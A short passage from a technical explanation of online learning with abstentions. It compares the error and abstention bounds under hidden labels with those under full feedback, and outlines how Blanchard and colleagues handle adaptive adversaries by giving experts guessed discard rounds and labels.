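Against an oblivious attacker, this learner makes mistakes of order βT and has expected clean abstentions of order

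d/β + d log³(2T).

For long streams, this matches the rate with full feedback. But in the example, the first term is 173 and the second is about 2,900, so the guarantee for 10,000 rounds is much weaker when labels are hidden after abstentions.

To handle adaptive attackers, Blanchard and colleagues also give each expert a guessed list of the rounds in which it will discard hypotheses and the labels it will use to discard them, so it needs no feedback. This multiplies the number of experts but increases the error bounds by only a constant factor.
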